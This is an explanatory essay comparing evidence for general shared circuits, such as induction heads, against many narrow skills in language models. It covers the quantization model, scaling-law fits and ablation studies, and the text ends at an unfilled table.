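# General-purpose shared circuits and many narrow skills in language models: the evidence for each

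## The question and the concepts it needs

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It uses a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. The network has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training it on a very large body of text. A trained model can do many things, such as finish a sum, continue a list, name a capital city, or repeat a name from several pages back. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as understanding the computational mechanisms behind neural networks' abilities. Researchers disagree about how many such mechanisms a model contains. It might have a separate one for almost every ability, or far fewer that it reuses across many abilities.

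Take a short travel plan:

> Itinerary for Ingrid Halvorsen
>
> 1. Fly to Manila and change planes.
> 2. Visit Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau.
> 3. Send the bill to Ingrid Halvorsen.

The model can predict the final surname by copying, since the same surname followed "Ingrid" in the first line. It can predict the "3" at the start of the last line by counting. Predicting "Palau" requires recall, because nothing earlier in the plan identifies the country. The model can only get it right if its weights store this rather obscure fact from training.

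Copying, counting and recall look like unrelated abilities, and a model could well have a separate mechanism for each. But each prediction depends on earlier text: the surname after the first "Ingrid", the "2" one line up, the word "Ngerulmud" a few words back. One part of the model that fetches material from earlier positions could in principle serve all three, with only the last step differing. Deciding between these descriptions requires some vocabulary, most of which comes from how the models work.

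### How a model computes a prediction

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is in bits if the logarithm is base 2. If the next token is "Palau", a model that gave it a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and a model that gave it 1/64 has a loss of 6 bits. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss. To find each step, the training program computes the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight.

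Training reduces the average loss per token, so a mechanism's value depends on how many bits it saves when it helps and how often it helps. A mechanism's use frequency is the fraction of tokens on which it improves the prediction. Suppose a mechanism for the geography of Palau saves 5 bits on one token in ten million. It would lower the average loss by half a millionth of a bit. A copying mechanism that saves only 1 bit, but on one token in twenty, would lower it a hundred thousand times as much.

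Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no computation itself and the layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it. After the last layer, the model converts the total at each token into probabilities for the next token.

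The shortest route through a transformer skips every layer: the vector for a token goes straight along the stream to the output. That route can only register which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". It is little use for "Halvorsen", because many surnames follow "Ingrid" in the world's text and the right one depends on the first line of the plan. Something has to carry information from one token to another, and in a transformer that is the work of the attention heads. An attention head takes information from the residual stream at some tokens and adds it to the stream at another. In symbols, the head adds to token *i* the sum

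Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the stream at token *j*, Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token *i* places on token *j*, and the matrices W_V and W_O fix what the head takes and in what form it lands. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the choice of where to take information from is separable from the choice of what to take. This is what makes a general copying head possible at all, since a rule for where to look need not involve any particular name.

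An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block follows the attention heads in each layer and works on one token at a time. The block expands the stream vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and compresses the result back into the stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. The recall of "Palau" may well happen here, since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) lists storing knowledge among the plausible functions of MLP blocks. These blocks have been hard to understand, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their 2021 analysis partly because they had had much less success with them than with attention.

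Researchers use "component" to mean an attention head or a whole MLP block. The transformer's design allows components to share work or keep it separate. Whatever one component adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later one cancels it, so every later component can use it. But a head usually works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger stream, and two heads can easily write to unrelated directions and so never interact. The design alone doesn't determine whether models rely on shared circuits or many narrow skills, so we have to look inside trained models to find out.

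### Finding the parts behind a behaviour

A circuit is a small subset of a model's parts, with their connections, that is causally responsible for a behaviour. The circuit for the final "Halvorsen" might consist of a few attention heads and one or two MLP blocks. Many parts of a model are active whenever a surname appears without contributing to the prediction of it, so researchers intervene on the parts to find those that do contribute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that such interventions test whether a part is necessary, sufficient or otherwise causally relevant for a behaviour only on a specified set of inputs.

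The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a part of the network by setting its output to zero or to an average, to see what the network then does worse. If removing one head spoiled the prediction of "Halvorsen" but not those of "3" and "Palau", that head would appear to be specialized. If all three predictions got worse, the head might belong to a shared mechanism, or the predictions might have worsened because removing any part reduces the network's capacity.

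Activation patching is less disruptive. The researcher runs the model on the original text and then on a version with one change, such as "Itinerary for Ingrid Pedersen" in the first line. She then repeats the original run, but replaces one component's output with its output from the altered run. If the model's prediction for the last word shifts from "Halvorsen" towards "Pedersen", that component carries information about the name.

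Patching needs a separate run of the model for each part. This is manageable for the 234 to 1,188 components in each of the models that Li and Subramani study, most of which have two to four billion weights. But each model also has between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. With this many parts, researchers use attribution scores, which estimate how much each part contributed to the output. A common method multiplies the difference in a part's activity between the two runs by the gradient of the output with respect to that activity. This scores every part at once, but only approximately. The granularity of the analysis is the size of the parts scored, whether whole components or single neurons.

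Features are a finer and more natural unit than neurons. A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it runs, and a feature is a direction in those activations that represents one property of the input, such as "this line belongs to a numbered list" or "this is a place in the Pacific". A feature may coincide with a single neuron, but it can also be spread over many. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition, which is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping combinations. This works because most features are rarely active. Few tokens involve both Pacific capitals and the arithmetic of lists, for example, so those features seldom interfere with each other. Superposition still causes some interference when overlapping features are active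 together, and it makes some neurons respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network used to separate features that a model has packed together. Researchers train it to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry is only a candidate feature until researchers have checked that it means something and that changing it changes the model's behaviour as expected. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that a good reconstruction of the activations does not show this.

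Because of superposition, two tasks can use the same component without sharing an operation. Suppose that the same MLP block contributes to predicting both "3" and "Palau". The block might perform one operation that both predictions need, or it might hold two unrelated operations that use the same neurons. As Li and Subramani observe, someone who counts whole components would find that the two tasks share a part in either case.

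### Power laws and the long tail

Much of the argument depends on how often a model uses each of its mechanisms. The usual guess is that these frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do. The table illustrates the pattern with counts of some words from Mark Twain's *Tom Sawyer*, which is about 71,700 words long.

| Word | Rank | Times used | Rank × times used |
|---|---|---|---|
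| the | 1 | 3,332 | 3,332 |
| he | 10 | 877 | 8,770 |
| one | 50 | 172 | 8,600 |
| turned | 200 | 51 | 10,200 |
| name | 400 | 21 | 8,400 |
| family | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |

From about the tenth word on, the product in the last column stays between roughly 8,000 and 10,000, so frequency is close to a constant divided by rank. A word twice as far down the list occurs about half as often. The most common words do not fit well, which is typical. The general form of a power law is frequency = C / rankˢ, where C is a constant and the exponent *s* sets how fast the frequencies fall. For words, *s* is close to 1.

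Under such a law, the rare items never become negligible as a group. With an exponent of 1, the words ranked 201 to 400 take up about as much of the running text as those ranked 101 to 200, because there are twice as many of them and each occurs about half as often. Of the 8,018 different words in *Tom Sawyer*, 3,993 occur exactly once. Together they make up less than 6 percent of the text, which is still more than "the" does. The many rarely used items form the long tail. If a model's mechanisms are distributed in a similar way, a few of them are used constantly and a great many exist to handle rare tokens like "Palau".

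### Two pictures, and one in between

The narrow-skills picture holds that a model learns a very large number of separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling the capital of Palau, each of which it either has or lacks. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) call these skills quanta and conjecture that their use frequencies follow a power law, so that most are rarely used. On this picture, a larger model differs from a smaller one mainly because it has learned more of the rarely used quanta.

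On the general-mechanisms picture, a model relies mostly on a small set of operations, each of which does the same thing in many unrelated contexts. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "Ingrid Halvorsen" appears in a text and "Ingrid" appears again later, such a head would predict "Halvorsen" even if the name had never come up in training. Li and Subramani raise this picture as one reading of their findings and suggest that such reuse could help explain why models can handle texts unlike any they were trained on.

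An intermediate view is that the skills are many and narrow but the language model builds them out of shared parts. To continue a numbered list, it might combine a general head that looks back to the previous item with a small specialised piece that turns a 2 into a 3. To name the country of Ngerulmud, it might use another general head and one stored fact. Michaud and colleagues allow for this view. They treat the quanta as independent in their own model, but they list that among its limitations and remark that it could make more sense to think of the quanta as a hierarchy in which some depend on others.

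The intermediate picture shows why a long list of skills is weak evidence for a long list of parts. There are about 75 million ways to choose five parts from 100. Even if only a tiny fraction of those combinations did anything useful, there could be far more skills than parts, and counting behaviours would give a very different total from counting machinery. The two original pictures conflict only when they are claims about the same thing, and a fair amount of the disagreement is over what to count.

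### Why the number of mechanisms matters

Michaud and colleagues argue that if the narrow-skills picture is right, understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta. Each quantum could be studied separately, but the list would be enormous and most of the quanta on it would rarely be active. If models rely mostly on general mechanisms, a much shorter study could explain a large part of what they do.

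Elhage and colleagues argue that such explanations matter in practice because people keep discovering capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training. The two pictures call for different ways of looking for these capabilities. If a harmful ability is its own quantum, it lies somewhere in the tail, and a thorough enough search of the model's parts should find it. If it is instead a new combination of ordinary parts, even a complete inventory of parts would not reveal it, and researchers would have to study how the parts combine.

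The number of mechanisms also affects whether anyone can change one behaviour without changing others. Palau moved its capital from Koror to Ngerulmud in 2006, and a model trained largely on older text might still give the old answer. Several editing methods correct such a fact by rewriting particular weight matrices. If the fact has its own mechanism, the edit should change only that fact. If the same matrices also support counting or the recall of other capitals, the edit may disturb those behaviours too, which is Li and Subramani's worry. They think the worry applies less directly to methods that leave the weights unchanged and push the activations along a chosen direction, since a direction is a more specific target than a whole component.

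## The case for many narrow skills: the quantization model

Adding weights or training data to a language model lowers its average loss smoothly, roughly along a power law. On particular tasks, though, performance sometimes jumps abruptly, and a larger model succeeds where smaller ones failed almost completely. Michaud and colleagues devised the quantization model to explain both facts. They suppose that a network acquires its skills one at a time, and that there are so many skills that averaging smooths out the separate steps.

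Their theory has three hypotheses:

1. Predicting text requires a countable set of skills and pieces of knowledge, the quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the more useful ones first. A larger network therefore learns everything a smaller one does, plus some quanta from further down the list.
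3. The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law.

The first two hypotheses allow a quantum to be broad or narrow. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible module that might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or supply some other basic skill, so a general copying mechanism could count as one quantum that is used very often. Only the third hypothesis makes the typical quantum narrow, because it implies that most quanta are rarely used.

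### From use frequencies to a scaling law

Number the quanta from the most used to the least used. The third hypothesis gives the use frequency of quantum *k* as

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and the constant ζ(α+1) makes the frequencies add up to 1. To keep the sums simple, Michaud and colleagues assume that each token depends on only one quantum. They also assume that the average loss on the tokens that need a quantum is *b* before the network learns it and *a* afterwards, with the same two values for every quantum.

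A network that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

L = a · (p₁ + … + pₙ) + b · (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

Since all the frequencies add up to 1, this is the same as

L = a + (b − a) · (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum in the last brackets is the fraction of tokens whose quantum the network still lacks. For large *n* an integral approximates it well, and the integral of k^−(α+1) from *n* to infinity is n^−α / α. So

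L − a ≈ (b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1)) · n^−α

The reducible loss, the part that further learning could remove, falls as a power of the number of quanta learned. The exponent of this power law is one less than the exponent of the use frequencies.

How fast the reducible loss falls depends heavily on α. To halve it, a network has to learn between five and six times as many quanta if α is 0.4, but about 4,200 times as many if α is 0.083, the value Michaud and colleagues measured in real language models.

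Assuming that every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount is convenient but not essential. Suppose that before learning a quantum, the network can predict the relevant token only from how common it is, and that afterwards it predicts the token perfectly. Rare quanta then reduce the loss more per use, because predictions based on frequency are worse for rare tokens, and the loss follows a power law with a small logarithmic correction. If learning a quantum instead multiplies the right token's probability by a fixed factor, the reducible loss follows the same power law as before.

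To relate loss to network size, Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of weights. The number of quanta learned is then proportional to the number of weights, *N*, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α.

For data scaling, they assume that a network learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. Among *D* training examples, about D · p_k use quantum *k*, so the last quantum the network learns, quantum *n*, satisfies D · pₙ = τ. Because pₙ falls as n^−(α+1), the number of quanta learned grows as D^(1/(α+1)). By the loss law, the reducible loss then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

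The data exponent, α/(α+1), is always smaller than the parameter exponent, α. Doubling the number of quanta takes twice as many weights but more than twice as much text, because the added quanta are rarer than the earlier ones. Michaud and colleagues get the data exponent again for a network that sees each text only once and is limited by training steps, assuming that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its use frequency.

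### A data set made of 500 skills

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial data set with known quanta, called multitask sparse parity. The parity of a set of bits is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. Each input in their main experiment has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it determines which three task bits matter. The network must output the parity of those three bits.

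The data set therefore contains 500 subtasks, each with its own three bits to find. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law with α = 0.4, which makes the most common one about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. The researchers trained small networks with a single hidden layer, varying its width from 10 to 500 neurons and the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

The average loss fell smoothly, close to a power law, but the loss on any one subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped steeply. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and they learned more of them when they had more data or more neurons. The smooth average was made up of hundreds of sudden improvements at different points, as the theory predicts.

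The exponents matched less well. For training steps, the theory predicted 0.29 but the measured value was about 0.45, because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. The time to learn a subtask scaled as its frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. The parameter exponent was below the prediction when α was small and above it when α was large. The data exponent was well above the prediction for small α. Michaud and colleagues attributed the gap in the data exponent to ending each run at its lowest average loss, before the network had learned some of the subtasks. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the number grew with data roughly as predicted.

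Parity is also an unusually favourable task for producing steep drops, because a network gains nothing from a partial solution. Someone who knows two of the three relevant bits still has only an even chance of guessing the parity. Steep drops would be much more surprising in text prediction, where partial knowledge usually helps. For example, a model that knows only that Ngerulmud is somewhere in the Pacific can already raise the probability of "Palau".

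### Individual tokens in real models

For evidence from real text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a suite of language models from the research group EleutherAI that differ mainly in size. They recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for seven models, which ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, not counting the embedding tables that translate between tokens and vectors. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law in the number of weights, with an exponent of about 0.083. The largest model did not fit the trend, and they left it out of the measurement.

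Under the derivation's assumptions, the loss on each token should drop from high to low as soon as a model is big enough to learn that token's quantum. Some tokens behaved this way, but on most, the loss improved at several different model sizes. Michaud and colleagues describe the difference with two terms from genetics. A monogenic token depends on one quantum, so its loss should drop once. A polygenic token depends on several quanta, which models may learn at different sizes, each improving the prediction a little. On this reading, most tokens in natural text are polygenic.

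The final "Halvorsen" in the travel plan could well be polygenic. A small model might have learned only that a surname tends to follow "Ingrid", a larger one that Scandinavian surnames are likelier, and an even larger one might copy the name from the first line. Loss on this token would then fall in three steps, though with only seven models to compare, the steps might look like a gradual slope.

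This interpretation is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to test, because any loss curve that only goes down is consistent with it. A single drop counts as one quantum, several drops count as several, and a perfectly smooth decline could always be the sum of many small ones. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their two terms presuppose the hypothesis. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and they accept that treating scaling as a smooth process might be simpler. They also raise the possibility that a larger network learns something altogether different from a smaller one, rather than the same quanta plus more, which would contradict the second hypothesis.

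Even the abrupt drops are uncertain evidence. Only one model was trained at each size, and two models that differ only in their random starting weights can assign quite different probabilities to the same token. Among 10 million curves with seven points each, some will show a single sharp drop by chance. Michaud and colleagues suggest training several models at every size and checking whether the drops remain after averaging across them.

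Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue more generally, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many sudden abilities are artefacts of how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50 to 90 percent, its score on the whole answer rises from 3 to 59 percent, so the scoring rule makes steady improvement look sudden. This objection applies less to the Pythia curves because they plot the loss on single tokens, which falls with every increase in the probability of the right answer. It does undermine the older benchmark results that first made sudden abilities look common.

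The smooth average loss doesn't show whether skills are discrete either, since the derivation hardly depends on discreteness. Suppose every skill improved gradually, and the skill at rank *k* improved along the same curve as the first but needed a network *k* times as large. The average reducible loss would still fall as a power law with exponent α, as long as the loss on each skill eventually fell faster than the average. Only the constant in front would change. Much of the narrow-skills picture could therefore hold without discreteness, as long as there are many skills with very unequal frequencies of use and networks learn the common ones first.

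The Pythia losses are distributed differently from those in the parity experiment, which complicates the case. In the parity experiment, a network either solves a subtask or guesses, so its losses cluster around two values. In Pythia, losses near zero are by far the most common, and the rest spread over a wide range without forming a second cluster. Most of the average loss comes from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, where the model gives the right answer a probability of at most about 3 percent.

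### Grouping predictions by their gradients

Loss curves show which tokens a model can predict, but not whether it uses the same weights to predict two of them. Michaud and colleagues tried to find that out with a method they call quanta discovery from gradients, which compares the gradients of the loss on single tokens. If the model predicts two tokens with the same module, both gradients should be large for that module's weights and point in similar directions. If it uses unrelated modules, the gradients should hardly overlap.

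They applied the method to the smallest Pythia model, which has about 70 million weights in all, in the following steps:

1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly, with a probability of more than 90 percent.
2. Compute the gradient for each token with respect to the weights in the attention and MLP layers, leaving out the embedding tables.
3. Scale each gradient to the same length, so that only its direction counts.
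4. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients, and convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1.
5. Divide the tokens into a chosen number of groups, such as 400, so that similarity is high within groups and low between them.

Many but not all of the resulting clusters made sense. One contained various numbers that each continued a numerical sequence, such as the "3" in the travel plan. Another contained line breaks. Most clusters contained predictions of the same token, usually made for a shared reason.

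The predictions within many clusters share an output token, which is a reason for caution. The gradient depends on which token the model should have predicted as well as on how the model arrived at its prediction. Two correct predictions of a comma may therefore have similar gradients in the last layers even if the model reached them in quite different ways. A single mechanism that outputs a different word each time may also produce gradients that hardly resemble one another. Michaud and colleagues call gradient similarity a crude proxy for shared mechanisms. They add that assigning every token to one cluster treats each token as monogenic, which is probably unrealistic.

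Michaud and colleagues used the clusters to test the third hypothesis. If each cluster corresponds to a quantum, its size should be proportional to how often that quantum is used. A parameter exponent of 0.083 implies that frequency of use falls as rank to the power −1.083. They repeated the clustering with many different numbers of clusters, plotted size against rank, and measured the slope along the upper edge of the combined curves. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was about −1.24.

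They regard this as compatible with −1.08, since they estimate the uncertainty of the method at 0.2 or more. But the cluster sizes are consistent with the theory mostly because an uncertainty that large makes them consistent with a wide range of theories. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the reducible loss would take more than 30 million times as many quanta at the low end of that range, and about five times as many at the high end.

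A control experiment supports the same conclusion. Michaud and colleagues ran the method on a network trained on multitask sparse parity and measured a slope of about −1.1, when the true slope was −1.4. If the method flattened the Pythia curve by as much, the true slope there would be around −1.5, further from the predicted value. Some of the Pythia curves do not look like clean power laws, although simulated data with a true power law and a lot of noise produced similar shapes.

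The choice of tokens also limits the result. The theory is meant to explain how the average loss falls, and most of that loss comes from tokens the model predicts badly. But the clusters contain only tokens that one small model already predicts well. Tokens the model gets wrong were left out because they would reveal no successful mechanism. The cluster sizes and the loss curves therefore mostly reflect different parts of the text.

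### Tokens that copying can predict

Before clustering, Michaud and colleagues also removed many of the tokens that the model could have predicted by copying from earlier in the text. They dropped any token that completed a three-token sequence already in the context. In the travel plan, the model might process "Halvorsen" as the three tokens "Hal", "vors" and "en". When the name appears again, the filter would remove "vors", because the sequence "Ingrid", "Hal", "vors" has already appeared. It would keep "Hal", because the word before "Ingrid" was "for" the first time and "to" the second. The researchers say the filter is not very comprehensive.

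Copying is the standard example of a general mechanism, and a cluster for it would probably have been among the largest. Without that cluster, the cluster-size curve provides no evidence about how much of the text the most general mechanism covers. Michaud and colleagues do not report what share of tokens the filter removed. They say only that such tokens are "quite common", and they worried that so many would make it harder to find diverse quanta.

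Their second reason for the filter matters more here. In early experiments, the method had trouble putting the copying tokens into one cluster. If a model copies names, numbers and nouns with the same few heads, a method for detecting shared mechanisms should group those predictions together. This difficulty suggests that the method may split a general mechanism into many small clusters according to what the mechanism outputs. It would then find many narrow skills whether or not the model had them. The model may instead have several partly separate copying mechanisms, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

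Michaud and colleagues also ran the method on a 33-million-weight model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and they don't mention using a copying filter for that run. Several clusters were very narrow. One consisted of the word "time" after "Once upon a", and another of commas after phrases like "A few moments later". But one cluster consisted of nouns repeated from earlier in the story, including "sunflower", "door" and "wagon". This looks like a single operation applied to unrelated words. It is one hand-picked cluster out of 400, but it shows that the method can sometimes detect a more general skill when repeated words like these remain in the sample.

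### The disputed exponents

The relation between the two exponents can be tested without identifying any quanta. If the parameter exponent is α, the data exponent should be α/(α+1), so the loss should always fall more slowly with data than with model size. Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with exponents published in earlier studies. In one large group of results, most of the data exponents were smaller than the parameter exponents, but overall they found the evidence too messy to support or contradict their theory.

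In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which described the language model Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss of several hundred training runs and obtained exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given that parameter exponent, the theory predicts about 0.25 for data. The match is fair, and slightly better than for a theory on which the two exponents are equal. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published figure and found that the original fit had been poor. Their own fit gives about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. With a parameter exponent of 0.35, the theory predicts 0.26 for data, and under the theory, the data exponent cannot be the larger of the two.

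The Pythia models deviate in the opposite direction. Given their parameter exponent of 0.083, their loss should fall with the number of training steps at an exponent of about 0.077, but Michaud and colleagues measured exponents between 0.037 and 0.06.

It is unclear how much these discrepancies count against the theory. Some of its predicted exponents were also far off on multitask sparse parity, where quanta exist by construction, so the errors on natural text could reflect the details of training more than an absence of quanta. But if a predicted exponent can be off by half even when the theory is true, an accurate prediction is not much evidence for the theory either.

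### A joint law for size and data

The original theory treats model size and data as separate limits on the number of quanta, and the tighter limit determines that number. Michaud and colleagues noted that this is too simple, since larger networks in practice learn more from the same data. Michaud's 2026 essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* derives a law in which the number of quanta depends on both size and data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this law on models trained repeatedly on the same limited text.

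The usual alternative is the law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, in which size and data contribute separately:

L = E + A / N^α + B / U^β

Here *N* is the number of weights, *U* is the number of unique training tokens, *E* is the loss that no amount of either can remove, and the other letters are constants to fit. Because the two terms are added, extra text should lower the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Xu and colleagues found that it helps large models more. We would expect this if models were learning quanta, because extra text supplies enough examples to learn more of the rare skills, but a small model lacks the capacity to learn them.

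In the quanta version, the number of skills learned is 1 / (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α))), which gives

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

When text is unlimited, this reduces to the earlier law for parameters, and when size is unlimited, to the earlier law for data. Xu and colleagues then added a constant ρ that adjusts how abruptly the limit from size gives way to the limit from data. They call the result SoftQ:

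L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

With ρ = 1 this is the quanta law, and with a very large ρ it becomes the original theory, in which only the tighter limit counts.

Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion weights, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens, tuning the training settings separately for each of the 20 combinations. They fitted four laws to the results, including one by Muennighoff and colleagues that discounts repeated text. In a harder test, they fitted each law without the 400-million-token models, then used it to predict those models' results. They also fitted the laws to an independent set of results by Kim and colleagues. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in each case.

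| Law | Constants fitted | All 20 models | Predicting 400 million tokens | Kim and colleagues' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

These differences matter because the training technique that Xu and colleagues were studying lowered the loss by about 0.03 at most, roughly the size of the Chinchilla law's errors. The quanta law did better than both older laws with fewer adjustable constants, including on data from other researchers.

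This is the best quantitative support for the quanta picture so far, but other assumptions can produce the same formula. Xu and colleagues mention that Merrill and colleagues independently derived the same behaviour at the two extremes in work on "expressivity-aware scaling laws". The constant ρ, which accounts for much of SoftQ's accuracy, describes the shape of the transition and does not follow from any of the three hypotheses. The fitted curve has a data exponent of 0.125, which corresponds to an α of about 0.14. That is well above the 0.083 from Pythia, although the two studies used different text and training methods and may not be directly comparable. Xu and colleagues caution that their models and data sets are small compared with those of leading language models.

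Good fits of this kind also do not show how a model implements its skills, because the formula depends on how many skills the model has learned and how often each is useful. On the intermediate view, each new skill would add a small specialised piece and rely on general heads for the rest. The skills would be used just as often, and each would still add a roughly fixed number of weights, so the loss would follow the same curve.

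## The case for general mechanisms: induction heads and other recurring heads

Michaud and colleagues' clusters leave out many easily copied tokens, and the evidence for general mechanisms is strongest for copying. Researchers have worked out, step by step, how small models copy tokens, and have found heads in much larger models that behave the same way.

### How the induction circuit copies

When "Ingrid" appears for the second time in the travel plan, the next token should be "Hal", the first piece of "Halvorsen". More generally, the text has the form [A][B] … [A], and the model should predict [B]. To do this, an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and the two form the induction circuit.

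The weight that a head places on an earlier token depends on two vectors. The head multiplies the stream at the current token by one matrix to get a query, and the stream at each earlier token by another matrix to get a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head places on that token. The circuit uses this as follows:

1. At the first "Hal", the previous-token head takes the identity of the token just before it, "Ingrid", and adds it to the stream. The stream at "Hal" now holds the token itself and, in other directions, a record of its predecessor.
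2. At the second "Ingrid", the induction head computes its query from the current token. It computes its keys from the records of predecessors, so the best match is "Hal", whose recorded predecessor is "Ingrid".
3. The induction head places most of its weight on "Hal" and copies the identity of that token into the stream at the second "Ingrid". This raises the probability of "Hal" as the next token.

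One step later, "Hal" is the current token and the same procedure finds "vors", then "en", until the model has repeated the whole surname.

Step 2 only compares two representations of a token, and step 3 passes on whichever token the comparison selected, so the circuit doesn't store the pair "Ingrid" and "Hal". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the rule is the same whatever A and B are. The model must have learned to represent each token, but it need not have seen the two together. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and one circuit can in principle handle all of them.

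Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied induction heads in small transformers trained on an artificial task. Each sequence contained two labels, and the network had to choose the one that belonged to a final query item. At first it picked one of the two at random. Its accuracy then jumped to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed, and it could also handle items and pairs of labels that were absent from its training data. Cutting the direct route from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the network was relying on the second layer's induction heads.

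Olsson and colleagues report signs of a different circuit in GPT-2 that produces the same copying behaviour. In this circuit, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that copying in larger models generally involves more than the two-head circuit, but that these models still retrieve tokens by matching repeated stretches of text.

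### The evidence from training

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. When the sequence repeats, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, which they call prefix matching, and raise that token's probability. Because the sequence is random, the model can't rely on memorized stock phrases.

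"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers at many points during training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. For the large models, this was one or two percent of the way through training. The change produced a visible bump in the average loss curve.

In the same period, the models became much better at using long contexts. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.22 bits to about 0.58 bits, then stayed about the same for the rest of training. It was similar in models of very different sizes.

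Predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel changed as one would expect if the models had learned to copy. The models became better at finishing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" each time before. A general copying rule therefore makes predictions worse wherever the text departs from its earlier pattern.

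The formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning may coincide because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might at this point learn to combine heads from different layers, which would make many other mechanisms possible too. To test the link between induction heads and the improvement, they changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it. This gave heads information about the preceding token without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models showed it earlier.

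The most direct evidence came from ablation, which Olsson and colleagues ran only on models with at most six layers. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all of the improvement with context came from induction heads. Removing the heads also did harm in small models with MLP blocks, but Olsson and colleagues regard this as only suggestive evidence that the heads were the main cause. For large models, their claim that induction heads might explain most in-context learning (a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it) was a hypothesis based on correlations and a few examples.

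### Ablations in a larger model

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) reports ablations in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The task uses a four-by-four grid with a common word such as "apple" or "milk" in each cell. The model never sees the grid. It reads a random walk of 1,400 words, in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid, and has to predict a valid next step. Accuracy is the total probability the model gives to the neighbours of the current word.

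Park and colleagues had found earlier that the model's internal representations of the words came to be arranged like the grid. They took this to mean that the model built a map and used it to choose the next step. The induction circuit is a simpler explanation, because any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be a neighbour of "apple". The post tests this by setting the outputs of selected heads to zero.

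| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy after a long walk |
|---|---|
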